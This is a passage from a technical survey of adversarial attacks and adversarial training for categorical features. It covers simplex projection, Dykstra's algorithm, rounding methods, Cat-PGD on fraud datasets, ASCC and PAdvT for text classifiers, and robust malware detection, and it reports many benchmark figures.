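The threshold is 0.15 and the projection is (0.45, 0.55, 0), so the card is now 45% Visa, 55% Mastercard and 0% American Express.

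Dividing the three entries by their sum would also give a point on the simplex, (0.43, 0.50, 0.07). But this point is 0.265 from the result of the gradient step, compared with 0.235 for the projection, and it leaves a small weight on American Express. Division also fails when entries are negative or sum to zero. The projection works for any vector and, apart from the sorting, takes only a few additions per entry.

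### Meeting the cost limit at the same time

The fractional vector also has to stay within the attacker's budget. The projection onto a weighted l1 limit works much like the one above. Let $\delta$ be the change from the original one-hot vector and $w$ the weights. The projected change is

$$\delta_j^{*}=\mathrm{sgn}(\delta_j)\,\max\big(|\delta_j|-\lambda w_j,\,0\big),$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ is the smallest number that brings the cost within the budget. Entries with a higher price shrink more, and the current value, whose weight is zero, does not shrink at all. An appendix to the 2022 paper finds $\lambda$ by sorting the ratios $\delta_j/w_j$. Since that paper has no simplices, a single projection of this kind finishes the step.

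Kireev and colleagues need a point that lies in the simplices and within the budget at once. Projecting onto one set usually moves the point out of the other, so they use Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between the two. Plain alternating projection does this as well. For general convex sets, as Vestini and Kempf (2025) explain in *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm*, the plain version is only guaranteed to approach some point in both sets, which may not be the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm remembers the correction each projection made and adds it back before projecting onto the same set again. With $\Pi_S$ for the projection onto the simplices and $\Pi_C$ for the one onto the cost set, a round consists of

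$$z=\Pi_S(x+p),\quad p\leftarrow x+p-z,\quad x\leftarrow \Pi_C(z+q),\quad q\leftarrow z+q-x,$$

where $p$ and $q$ hold the two corrections and start at zero.

Suppose now that the attacker has 10 dollars, that a Visa costs 20 and that an American Express costs 25. A second gradient step of the same size as before takes (0.45, 0.55, 0) to (1.05, 0.25, 0.1). The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which moves half of the card to Visa for exactly 10 dollars. Dykstra's algorithm approaches it as follows:

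| Round | After the simplex projection | After the cost projection | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.900, 0.100, 0) | (0.5, 0.100, 0) | 0.600 |
| 2 | (0.650, 0.250, 0.100) | (0.5, 0.250, 0) | 0.750 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.333, 0.083) | (0.5, 0.333, 0) | 0.833 |
| 4 | (0.556, 0.389, 0.056) | (0.5, 0.389, 0) | 0.889 |
| 20 | (0.500, 0.500, 0.000) | (0.5, 0.500, 0) | 0.9998 |

The algorithm in Kireev and colleagues' paper ends each round with the cost projection, so stopping early keeps the cost within budget but leaves a sum below 1. If the simplex projection came last instead, the sum would be 1 but the cost would be over budget. For example, the cost is 12.50 dollars after the simplex projection in round 4.

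Kireev and colleagues run 20 rounds, which is ample for three values but may not be for a feature with many more. Each simplex projection spreads the missing mass over all the entries, and the cost projection then removes it from every entry except the current value. With $d$ values, each round therefore closes only about $1/d$ of the gap between the sum of the entries and 1. Suppose there are 60 values, every switch costs 20 dollars, and the gradient step gives 1.05 for one new value, 0.25 for the current one and zero for the rest. After 20 rounds the entries sum to only 0.82, and it takes about 190 rounds to bring the sum within 0.01 of 1. This is an unfavourable case, because the budget is binding and all alternatives are expensive. Still, users of the method should print the sum and cost of each feature after projection, since the loss alone will not reveal the problem.

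Dykstra's algorithm can also stall for an arbitrarily long time before it continues towards the solution, as Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Dykstra's algorithm*. During a stall, the point repeats the same positions while only the stored corrections change. Vestini and Kempf demonstrate this with a square and a line in the plane, where the algorithm stalls until its sixteenth cycle. For sets with flat sides, they derive how long a stall will last, so that their version can skip it. They also note that running a fixed number of iterations does not even guarantee a result closer to the solution than the starting point.

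Dykstra's algorithm is unnecessary for simplices with a single cost limit. The current value has weight zero, so the cost on the simplices is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j z_j$. One can therefore subtract $\lambda w$ from $v$, project the result onto each simplex by sorting, and raise $\lambda$ until the cost fits the budget. In the example, $\lambda=0.04$ turns (1.05, 0.25, 0.1) into (0.25, 0.25, −0.9), which projects onto the simplex at (0.5, 0.5, 0). One can find $\lambda$ to high precision by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, which takes a few dozen steps however many values a feature has. Every intermediate point lies exactly on the simplices, so only the cost can be slightly off, and choosing the upper end of the last interval keeps it within the budget.

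### When the relaxed set is tight

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. It is the smallest convex set that contains the points, so no convex relaxation can be tighter. A linear score has the same minimum over the hull as over the points, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value being averaged.

If every substitution has the same cost and the budget is a whole number $k$ of substitutions, the relaxed set (the simplices with the cost limit) is exactly the convex hull of the discrete attack set. Let $s_i$ be the share of feature $i$ that has moved away from its current value. In the relaxed set, these shares sum to at most $k$. Lay segments of length $s_1, s_2, \dots$ end to end on a line, draw a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and mark the points $u, u+1, \dots, u+k-1$. No segment is longer than 1, so each contains at most one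 mark, and segment $i$ contains one with probability $s_i$. Change the features whose segments contain a mark, choosing each new value with probability proportional to its entry in the fractional vector. Every record produced this way has at most $k$ substitutions, and their expected value is the fractional point. Conversely, all records with at most $k$ substitutions lie in the relaxed set, and so do their averages.

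For example, suppose $k=2$ and the shares are 0.8 for the email domain, 0.7 for the device and 0.5 for the card. The procedure changes the email domain and device with probability 0.5, the email domain and card with probability 0.3, and the device and card with probability 0.2. The email domain then changes in 80% of cases, the device in 70% and the card in 50%, as required, and no record has three changes.

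Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, proved a similar result for images in which an attacker may change up to $t$ pixels. The convex hull of these attacks is the box of permitted pixel values intersected with a scaled l1-like set. The proof covers pixels rather than one-hot groups, but a linear model of the fraud data can illustrate why both parts are needed. Suppose the most damaging device lowers the model's margin by 0.9, the most damaging email domain by 0.5 and the most damaging card by 0.1. An attacker with two substitutions can lower the margin by 1.4. With only the box, the attacker could change all three features and lower it by 1.5. With only the l1-like limit, the attacker could use both substitutions on the device, which would count its effect twice and lower the margin by 1.8.

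Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also found that the l1-like set has almost the same volume as the hull when there are many pixels, but gives much looser bounds. Comparing relaxations by volume can therefore mislead. Using the exact hull made an existing verification tool 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

A tight set guarantees that the relaxed and original problems have equal worst cases only for linear scores or, more generally, for losses that are convex in the input. A relaxed attack on a neural network can therefore be inaccurate even when the set is tight. The earlier example uses a single simplex, which is tight because it is the convex hull of its corners, yet the loss is 1.5 halfway between two cards and at most 0.4 for either card.

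With unequal prices, even the linear guarantee fails. An attacker with 10 dollars cannot buy a Visa card for 20, so his discrete attack set contains only records with the original card. The relaxed set lets him move half of the card's mass to Visa. If a full switch to Visa lowers a linear margin by 2, the relaxed attack lowers it by 1, while the real attacker cannot lower it by changing the card. With the IEEE-CIS prices from the previous section, the relaxed attack could first change the device and move to a yahoo.com address for 22 cents in total, then spend the remaining 9.78 dollars on moving 49% of the card's mass to Visa.

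Kireev and colleagues describe their relaxation as the tightest convex one. This is true for the one-hot vectors before the budget applies, and also when all prices are equal and the budget allows a whole number of changes. With the prices they use, the relaxed set is generally larger than the convex hull of the one-hot vectors within budget. Its extra corners lie where the budget limit cuts an edge of the product of simplices. Each edge connects two valid records that differ in one feature, so each extra corner is valid except for one feature, which mixes two values. For a linear score, the relaxed attack therefore gains at most one partial substitution at the end of its budget. This bound isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because the attack may find its highest loss far from any corner.

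Much of the excess is easy to remove. No reachable record can contain a value that costs more than the entire budget, so its entry can be set to zero before projecting onto the simplex of the remaining values. This step is an inference from the geometry and is not part of Kireev and colleagues' algorithm. With a budget of 10 dollars, it would rule out all changes of card and every email domain that costs more than 10 dollars. It would also speed up the projection, because fewer values remain. The step is even more relevant in their experiments because they cap all costs at 10,000 dollars to avoid numerical problems. Without it, an email domain that nobody can register could still receive 1% of the mass at 100 dollars, their largest budget for IEEE-CIS.

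Removing such values does not make the set fully tight. With 10 dollars, a fraudster can buy the cheapest paid domain (10 dollars) or a new device type (10 cents), but not both. The relaxed attack can still combine the whole device change with 99% of the paid domain. Further constraints could exclude such combinations, for example by requiring the shares of the two changes to sum to at most 1. But their number grows quickly with the number of features, and for most purposes checking the rounded record is simpler.

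### Rounding back to a valid record

Rounding has to turn each fractional vector back into a one-hot vector and should stay within the budget. The three common rules meet these requirements to different degrees.

The simplest rounding rule sets the largest entry of each feature to 1 and the rest to 0. It always produces a valid one-hot vector (with a rule for ties), but it often undoes the attack. For example, the projected vector (0.45, 0.55, 0) rounds to (0, 1, 0), the original Mastercard. When a feature has many possible values, this can happen even if the attack moves most of the mass off the original one. If the current email domain has 0.05 and 59 others share the remaining 0.95 equally, each of the others has about 0.016, so rounding restores the original domain.

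The same rule can also exceed the budget. On the simplex, a new value becomes the largest entry only if more than half of the mass has left the current one. With a budget of two substitutions, an attacker can move 60% of the mass to a new value in each of three features, for a total of 1.8, and keeping the largest entries then changes all three. The same can happen when the budget is in dollars. With 11 dollars, the relaxed attacker can move 55% of the mass to a 20-dollar Visa, but after rounding the change costs the full 20 dollars. The defender therefore has to check the budget again after rounding, even if the fractional vector was within it.

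Thresholding turns every entry above some level, usually 0.5, into 1 and the rest into 0. It suits features stored in a single 0/1 column but not one-hot groups. For a feature such as card brand, the simplex point (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has no entry above 0.5, so the record ends up with no brand. If the attack only kept each entry between 0 and 1, it can also produce (0.6, 0.7, 0.1), which becomes (1, 1, 0), a card with two brands. Neither result is a valid record. Restoring the original value discards the attack's change to that feature, and passing the record on unchanged tests the model on an impossible input.

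Sampling treats the entries of each feature as probabilities. From (0.45, 0.55, 0), it switches to Visa with probability 0.45 and otherwise keeps the Mastercard. Every draw gives a valid one-hot vector, and repeated draws can produce combinations that the largest-entry rule never would. However, a draw can exceed the budget. If $k=1$ and three features have each moved one third of their mass, which is within the relaxed limit, independent draws leave the record unchanged in 30% of cases, change one feature in 44% and change two or three in 26%. The draws that change two or three features have to be discarded. When all changes count equally towards the budget, the procedure with segments on a line avoids this problem, because it never selects more than $k$ features and still changes each one with the right probability.

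Xu and colleagues repeat the optimisation with several values of $\zeta$ and draw 100 records from each resulting distribution. Their attack counts as successful if any record is misclassified and within the limit on changes. *ElliCE* draws complete categorical assignments during the search and stops when one meets its condition. The results of both procedures depend on the number of draws. If a harmful combination has a probability of 1%, 100 independent draws have a 63% chance of finding it, and 500 draws have a more than 99% chance. Reports of tests that use sampling should therefore include the number of records drawn as well as the budget.

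The number of draws needed depends on how concentrated the distribution is. Xu and colleagues plotted the optimised weights for three features from an intrusion-prevention dataset, at budgets of one, three and five changes. In each plot, one value had a much larger weight than the others, so repeated draws would mostly give the same values for these features. But whole records can still vary a lot between draws when each feature's distribution is concentrated. If 20 features are drawn independently and each takes its most likely value with probability 0.9, only about 12% of draws have the most likely value for every feature.

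## Adversarial training on relaxed records

A relaxed attack usually ends at a fractional point, such as a card that is 45% Visa and 55% Mastercard. Adversarial training can then update the model on that point, on records sampled from it, or on the single record it rounds to. The experiments below date from 2016 to 2023, and most of their networks are small by current standards.

| Training input | Extra cost after the attack | Main risk |
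|---|---|---|
| Fractional point | None | The model gives up accuracy to withstand inputs that nobody can submit |
| Sampled records | Several draws per training record | Gradients are noisy, and draws can miss harmful combinations or exceed the budget |
| Rounded record | One rounding, plus a check of the budget and loss | Rounding can restore the original record, so the model learns nothing from the attack |

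Training on fractional points can also delay protection against real substitutions. Suppose a fraudulent transaction has a loss of 0.4 with its own Mastercard, 0.2 with a Visa, 1.2 with an American Express and 1.5 halfway between Visa and Mastercard. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means that the model misclassifies the input, so a fraudster could evade detection by using an American Express card. The relaxed attack chooses the midpoint because its loss is higher. Training lowers the loss there, but the American Express substitution keeps working until the midpoint's loss drops below 1.2 and the relaxed attack switches to American Express. Rounding the midpoint doesn't help, because it gives a Visa or a Mastercard, and the model already classifies both correctly. An attack that maximises the average loss of sampled records would shift its weight to American Express.

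### Cat-PGD

Kireev and colleagues train on fractional points. Their attack, Cat-PGD, runs inside every training step:

1. Start from the one-hot record, with a change $\delta$ of zero.
2. Pass $\bar x+\delta$ through the embedding matrix and the network, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
3. Add $\alpha$ times this gradient to $\delta$.
4. Project the result onto the simplices and the cost limit with 20 rounds of Dykstra's algorithm.
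5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 20 gradient steps.
6. Update the network and the embeddings to lower the loss on the final fractional record.

Step 3 uses the full gradient, whereas the l-infinity version of PGD uses only its sign. Entries with a larger effect on the loss therefore change more, but the attack hardly changes the record where the gradient is tiny. Each of the 20 steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training takes about 21 times as much computation as usual, not counting the projections. Running the graph search during training would still take far longer, at 1 to 10 seconds per example.

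They trained TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data, on three datasets: IEEE-CIS, a set of one million bank-account applications (BAF), and about 20 million simulated card transactions (Credit). They balanced the classes and attacked only fraudulent records. Clean accuracy in the table below is accuracy on unaltered records.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary TabNet, clean | Ordinary TabNet, attacked | Cat-PGD, clean | Cat-PGD, attacked |
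|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, 10 dollars | 79.0% | 40.1% | 74.9% | 72.6% |
| BAF, 1 dollar | 75.5% | 48.3% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Credit, 100 dollars | 83.1% | 70.6% | 72.8% | 72.6% |

On IEEE-CIS, if the ordinary network classifies about 79% of the benign half correctly, those records alone contribute 39.5 points of its 40.1%, so almost every fraudulent transaction must have evaded detection.

Whether the defence is worth using depends on what share of fraudsters attack. If all errors count equally, as in this test, Cat-PGD improves overall accuracy on IEEE-CIS once about 11% of fraudsters attack with the full budget. The break-even point is about 17% on BAF and 84% on Credit. On Credit, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 10.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2 points, which is a poor trade-off in most situations.

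Longer training can also reduce robustness. With a budget of 100 dollars on IEEE-CIS, adversarial accuracy on the test set rose from 51.5% after the first epoch (one pass over the data) to 61.2% after the fifteenth, then fell to 52.1% after the thirtieth. Kireev and colleagues responded by training for fewer epochs. Anyone who does the same should choose the stopping point on separate validation records, because choosing it on the test set makes the final score too optimistic. Each check on 1,000 records takes the graph search between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours, so frequent checks add a lot of time.

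### Comparison with the looser relaxation

Kireev and colleagues also trained TabNet on the looser relaxed set from *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. Cat-PGD did better in every setup they tried, both under attack and in clean accuracy, where its advantage was larger. They present these results as curves, without exact figures.

The difference in prices probably explains part of the advantage, because the older formula assigns low prices even to unobtainable email domains. The older relaxed set also contains impossible inputs, such as a record with two cards at once. The comparison changes both the prices and the relaxed set, so it cannot separate their effects.

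The 2022 paper found that adversarial training on IEEE-CIS for a budget of 30 dollars reduced the model's accuracy so much that replacing email domain, device and card with zeros was the better choice.

Cat-PGD needs the same comparison. Zeroing the three features reduced clean accuracy by 7.0 points in the 2022 experiments. In the 2023 experiments, the Cat-PGD model's accuracy under attack was 6.4 points below the ordinary network's clean accuracy. The two setups differ, so these figures do not show which method is better, but they are close enough to justify training the zeroed model too. A more careful version would remove only the distinctions that the attacker can afford to manipulate. With a budget of 10 dollars, the model would keep the card brand.

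### Transferring robust embeddings to trees

Tree-based models often beat neural networks on tabular data, and they do so on IEEE-CIS. A decision tree sorts records by a series of yes/no tests, so a small change in the input usually leaves its output unchanged and there is no useful gradient. Kireev and colleagues therefore train embeddings with a neural network and then give them to the trees:

1. Hold the embeddings fixed and train the rest of the network on unaltered records. Then hold the rest fixed and train the embeddings on Cat-PGD's fractional records. Repeat both stages in turn.
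2. Compute the distances between the embeddings of each feature's values. Group values that are closer than a chosen percentile of these distances, and replace each group with its average.
3. Train the trees in the usual way on the merged embeddings.

Merging is necessary because a tree can split between two numbers however close they are. In a test on BAF with boosted stumps (combined trees with one split each), the embeddings from step 1 gave an adversarial accuracy of 48.3% without merging. Merging with the percentile parameter at 0.15 raised this to 70.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 74.9% to 71.6%. Embeddings from standard adversarial training of the whole network reached an adversarial accuracy of at most 55.1%, and merging random embeddings reduced adversarial accuracy. So both the alternating training and the merging contributed.

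The paper lists a setting of 0.9 for a parameter with the same symbol, but its main result for boosted stumps on BAF, 68.1% clean and 67.7% under attack, matches the test at 0.2. The test at 0.15 did better on both measures, so users should tune this parameter themselves.

The main results for two common types of tree model are below. LightGBM adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and a random forest combines many separately trained trees. The budgets are the same as for TabNet.

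| Dataset | Model | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Robust embeddings, clean | Robust embeddings, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | LightGBM | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| IEEE-CIS | Random forest | 83.6% | 48.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| BAF | LightGBM | 74.1% | 49.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| BAF | Random forest | 72.3% | 42.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Credit | LightGBM | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% |
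| Credit | Random forest | 78.0% | 55.2% | 73.4% | 66.7% |

On IEEE-CIS, robust embeddings raise LightGBM's accuracy under attack by 24.6 points and lower its clean accuracy by 1.9 points. Both tree models with these embeddings beat the Cat-PGD network on that dataset, with and without an attack. The clean losses on BAF are larger, but part of them comes from the network used to train the embeddings. When Kireev and colleagues used a different network, FT-Transformer, to train them, LightGBM scored 71.4% on BAF both with and without the attack.

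Training the embeddings for IEEE-CIS took 9.5 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and fitting boosted stumps to them took a few seconds. An earlier method, which trains stumps directly against l1 changes, took 233 minutes. Its stumps were 52.4% accurate on unaltered records and 11.1% accurate under attack, compared with 66.9% and 44.7% for undefended stumps. Guessing would be about 50% accurate because the classes are balanced, so the earlier method may have failed to learn the task on this dataset.

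The embeddings also give some protection to a TabNet trained on unaltered records. On IEEE-CIS, this model scored 69.0% on clean records and 61.9% under attack, well behind full Cat-PGD training. On Credit, it scored 82.1% and 71.5%, which makes it a better choice than Cat-PGD unless about nine in ten fraudsters attack.

### When clean and adversarial accuracy are equal

The random forest with robust embeddings scores 81.0% on IEEE-CIS both with and without an attack. The most likely explanation is that merging gave the same embedding to most of the email domains and devices that an attacker can buy for 10 dollars. Substituting one for another then leaves the trees' input unchanged, so their prediction cannot change. If so, the forest is robust because it no longer distinguishes between these values, and losing those distinctions lowered its clean accuracy from 83.6% to 81.0%.

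The forest can still use some information from email, device and card. It can use the card brand, since a new card costs at least 20 dollars. It could also safely use some differences between email domains. If honest customers often have an earthlink.net address, the model can count such an address as evidence of honesty, because a fraudster with a yahoo.com address would have to pay 50 dollars to switch to one. Switching from earthlink.net to yahoo.com costs only 12 cents, but a fraudster gains nothing by giving up an address associated with honest customers. Merging the two domains would needlessly discard this information.

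Text classifiers show the same pattern. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) compare their own defence with one that gives a shared representation to all words that can replace one another. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews that models classify as positive or negative, the shared-representation defence scored 71.3% with and without an attack, while theirs scored 82.5% without an attack and 79.0% with one. Grouping loses accuracy because it can join words with different meanings. If one word can replace a second and the second can replace a third, all three share a representation. The same can happen to the bins of a numeric feature if an attacker can easily move a value from each bin to the next.

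Equal scores could also mean that the attack failed. The graph search follows whichever change raises the model's score most per dollar. If no single change affects a tree model's score but two together would, the search has no score increase to follow. One can test for this by computing the scores of all affordable combinations of changes for a sample of records. If the scores never change, the model does not use the attackable distinctions, and merging the affordable values by hand, without adversarial training, may work just as well.

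### Embedding balls and convex hulls for words

Much of this work started with text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, pointed out that small changes to many entries are inappropriate for one-hot words, so they applied the changes to the word embeddings instead. They used adversarial training as a regulariser, to reduce overfitting and improve accuracy on ordinary text, rather than to resist attackers.

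Their approach keeps the change within an l2 ball around the original embeddings. As *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) explains for the same type of training, the method approximates the loss near the embeddings by a linear function. If $g$ is the gradient and $\varepsilon$ the radius, the change that raises this approximation most is

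$$r=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

This requires only one extra gradient computation, but the ball corresponds poorly to the available substitutes. In the example matrix $Q$ from the introduction, the embedding of Mastercard is (1.0, −0.4), and the other three cards are between 1.36 and 1.58 away, so a ball of radius 1 around Mastercard contains none of them. A ball large enough to contain all three has almost ten times the area of the cards' convex hull, so most points in it are not mixtures of real cards.

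Dong and colleagues train in the convex hull of the allowed substitutes instead. Their method is called ASCC, for adversarial sparse convex combination. If word $i$ has the substitutes $s_{i1},\dots,s_{iT}$, including the word itself, and $v$ gives a word's embedding, the network receives

$$\hat v_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\hat w_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(\hat w_{il})}.$$

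The weights $w_{ij}$ form a point on the probability simplex, as in Cat-PGD, but the softmax formula makes projection unnecessary. There is also no limit on the number of changed words. The attack takes ten gradient steps on the unrestricted numbers $\hat w_{ij}$ and pays a penalty for mixing words. The penalty is $\alpha$ times the average over all words of the entropy,

$$H(w_i)=-\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij},$$

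which is zero for a real word and 0.69 for an even mixture of two.

For the training loss, Dong and colleagues follow TRADES, a version of adversarial training from image research. Ordinary adversarial training compares the prediction on the attacked input with the correct label. TRADES splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{x'} D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big).$$

The first part measures errors on the unaltered input. The second measures how far an attack can move the model's prediction from its prediction on that input, with $D$ measuring the difference. A larger $\beta$ shifts weight from clean accuracy to robustness.

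Dong and colleagues tested the methods on IMDB with an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word). The genetic attack and PWWS both use only real substitutes. The genetic attack repeatedly selects and recombines the most successful altered texts, while PWWS replaces words greedily in order of their influence.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under the genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
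| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| l2 ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Training in the convex hull lowers clean accuracy by about two points more than training in the ball, but gives far better protection. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because Xu and colleagues later obtained very different results for the ball. In their test, training in the ball gave an error of 32.5% on unaltered reviews and 56.6% under the genetic attack. This method seems sensitive to implementation details, although it performed much worse than ASCC in both papers.

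The entropy penalty gives direct evidence on how close to real words the training inputs should be. Dong and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for a convolutional network (CNN) on IMDB, without changing the convex hull itself:

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | Under the genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 75.1% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 78.2% | 75.7% |
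| 15 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 78.3% |

Moving the training inputs closer to real words improved accuracy under PWWS by more than 14 points, and clean accuracy rose until $\alpha=10$. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline at $\alpha=15$ to an attack that puts too much weight on avoiding mixtures and finds weaker perturbations. But accuracy under PWWS was still rising at $\alpha=15$, so the best value depends on the attack. The effect was much smaller on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where accuracy under PWWS rose only from 73.7% to 75.1% at $\alpha=10$.

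ASCC also adjusts more embeddings during training than the ball does. In the ball, the change $r$ is a fixed vector added to the original word's embedding, so training adjusts only that embedding. In ASCC, every substitute with a positive weight contributes to the input, so training adjusts all of their embeddings together. As with the fraud data, the resulting embeddings carry over to other models. An LSTM trained in the ordinary way on fixed ASCC embeddings scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for standard GloVe embeddings, and lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy. Full ASCC training reduced clean accuracy more for BERT, a larger pretrained language model, from 92.2% to 77.5%, while raising its accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2%.

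### Training on sampled records: PAdvT

Probabilistic adversarial training (PAdvT), by Xu and colleagues, trains on records sampled from the probabilities $\pi$ that their attack, PCAA, finds. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}\big[L(f(x';\theta),y)\big]-\lambda\Big[\sum_i-\log\pi_{i,x_i}-\zeta\Big]^{+}.$$

The second term is the attack's penalty for exceeding the threshold $\zeta$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each training step finds a distribution for every example in the batch, draws several records from each distribution with the Gumbel-softmax formula, and updates the model on the records' average loss. The drawn records are usually still slightly fractional.

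A fixed $\lambda$ would be difficult to choose. If it is too small, the attack ignores the budget, and if it is too large, the attack barely changes anything. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust it after every batch:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\Big[\lambda-\alpha\big(\zeta-\bar s\big)\Big]^{+},$$

where $\bar s$ is the batch average of the sum in the penalty and $\alpha$ is now a step size. With $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.4$, an average of 0.9 raises $\lambda$ to 1.05, and an average of 0.1 lowers it to 0.97. Since the update depends on the average, some examples can stay far above the threshold while others stay below it.

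Two details need checking before anyone reuses the method. The paper's algorithm lists the parameters of a clean model as its input, but its first line starts from a pretrained robust model, which would supply part of the final robustness. The scale of $\zeta$ is also unclear. Taken literally, the formula implies that if a distribution meets a threshold of 0.4, each draw has a probability of at least $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$ of leaving the entire text unchanged. Training on such draws would be very weak, so the code may scale the sum differently, for instance by averaging over words.

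Xu and colleagues tested PAdvT, and a version of it that uses the TRADES loss, with a character-based CNN on AG's News, a set of news articles. The comparison method, HotFlip, uses the gradient with respect to the one-hot input to estimate which single substitution raises the loss most, and trains on the result. The figures below are error rates, so lower is better. The last column shows the error rate under the attack that picks the most influential characters and tries all combinations on them.

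| Training | Clean error | Under HotFlip | Under PCAA | Under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| HotFlip | 14.0% | 60.1% | 63.5% | 64.3% |
| PAdvT | 14.6% | 45.4% | 49.5% | 50.7% |
| TRADES version, weight 1 | 13.9% | 46.2% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| TRADES version, weight 5 | 14.3% | 45.6% | 49.8% | 50.9% |

PAdvT's error under attack is about 14 percentage points lower than that of HotFlip training, and its clean error is nearly the same. It beats HotFlip training even against the HotFlip attack. The TRADES version is slightly more accurate on unaltered articles and slightly less robust. These last differences are so small that the choice of distribution over substitutions appears to matter more here than the choice between the two losses. Even the best of these models misclassifies about half of the articles under the strongest attack.

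On IMDB, Xu and colleagues varied the budget parameter $\zeta$. For the LSTM, the error rates were:

| $\zeta$ | Clean | Genetic attack | Exhaustive search | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.1% | 37.5% | 41.3% | 40.2% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 34.1% | 39.9% | 39.1% |
| 0.32 | 17.9% | 30.1% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.4 | 18.4% | 26.3% | 37.8% | 36.9% |

Raising $\zeta$ from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the clean error by 2.3 points. It lowers the error under the genetic attack by 11.2 points and under the other two attacks by only 3.3 to 3.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger $\zeta$ makes all attacks less successful, but the CNN's error under the genetic attack rose from 29.6% to 32.7% before falling to 28.5%. They consider 0.4 a good balance, but it was the largest value they tested, and all the attack errors were still falling at that point.

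ASCC was slightly better than PAdvT on IMDB. With the LSTM, ASCC had an error of 20.1% under the genetic attack and 34.7% under exhaustive search, compared with 22.3% and 37.3% for PAdvT. Under PCAA, the attack that PAdvT trains on, their errors were almost equal (34.0% and 33.9%). Xu and colleagues suggest that ASCC benefits from assuming that similar words have similar embeddings, which PAdvT does not need to assume. This is plausible for text, where the substitutes are synonyms. The convex hull of their embeddings is then small, and training on mixtures also covers the real words nearby. Card brands and email domains have no such similarity, so the advantage may not carry over to fraud data.

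The ranking is uncertain, though. In different parts of their paper, Xu and colleagues report errors of 22.3%, 26.0% and 26.3% for PAdvT with the LSTM under the genetic attack. This range is wider than the gap between PAdvT and ASCC.

### Training on rounded and other valid records

Rounding guarantees that the model trains only on inputs that could exist. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested it on Windows programs in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*. Each of their 22,761 features is 1 if the program uses a particular system function and 0 otherwise. The attacker may add any number of functions but, to keep the malware working, may not remove any. Because each feature is a separate yes/no value, any rounded vector that keeps the original 1s is valid.

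Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared four ways to generate training examples, each with 50 steps:

- Fixed rounding runs a gradient attack on fractional values and sets every entry above a fixed threshold to 1.
- Random rounding does the same with a random threshold for each entry, so an entry of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3.
- Multi-bit ascent moves from one valid vector to another and switches on all features with an above-average effect on the loss.
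- Single-bit ascent switches on only the most influential feature at each step.

Each method also compares its result with the original program and keeps the one with the higher loss. The table shows evasion rates, the share of malicious programs that the model classifies as benign. The last column gives the rates for an earlier attack that adds functions to raise the network's benign output.

| Training | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Multi-bit | Single-bit | Benign-output attack |
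|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Random rounding | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Multi-bit | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| Single-bit | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Benign-output attack | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

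Every defended model does well against the attack it trained on, but all except one fail badly against at least one other. The model trained with fixed rounding has a 6.4% evasion rate against that attack, the same as without an attack, but the benign-output attack evades it 99.2% of the time. Training on valid records therefore does not guarantee robustness if those records cover only a narrow part of the discrete attack set. Single-bit ascent is an extreme case because it can add at most 50 functions in 50 steps, so the model never trains on the much larger changes that other attacks can make.

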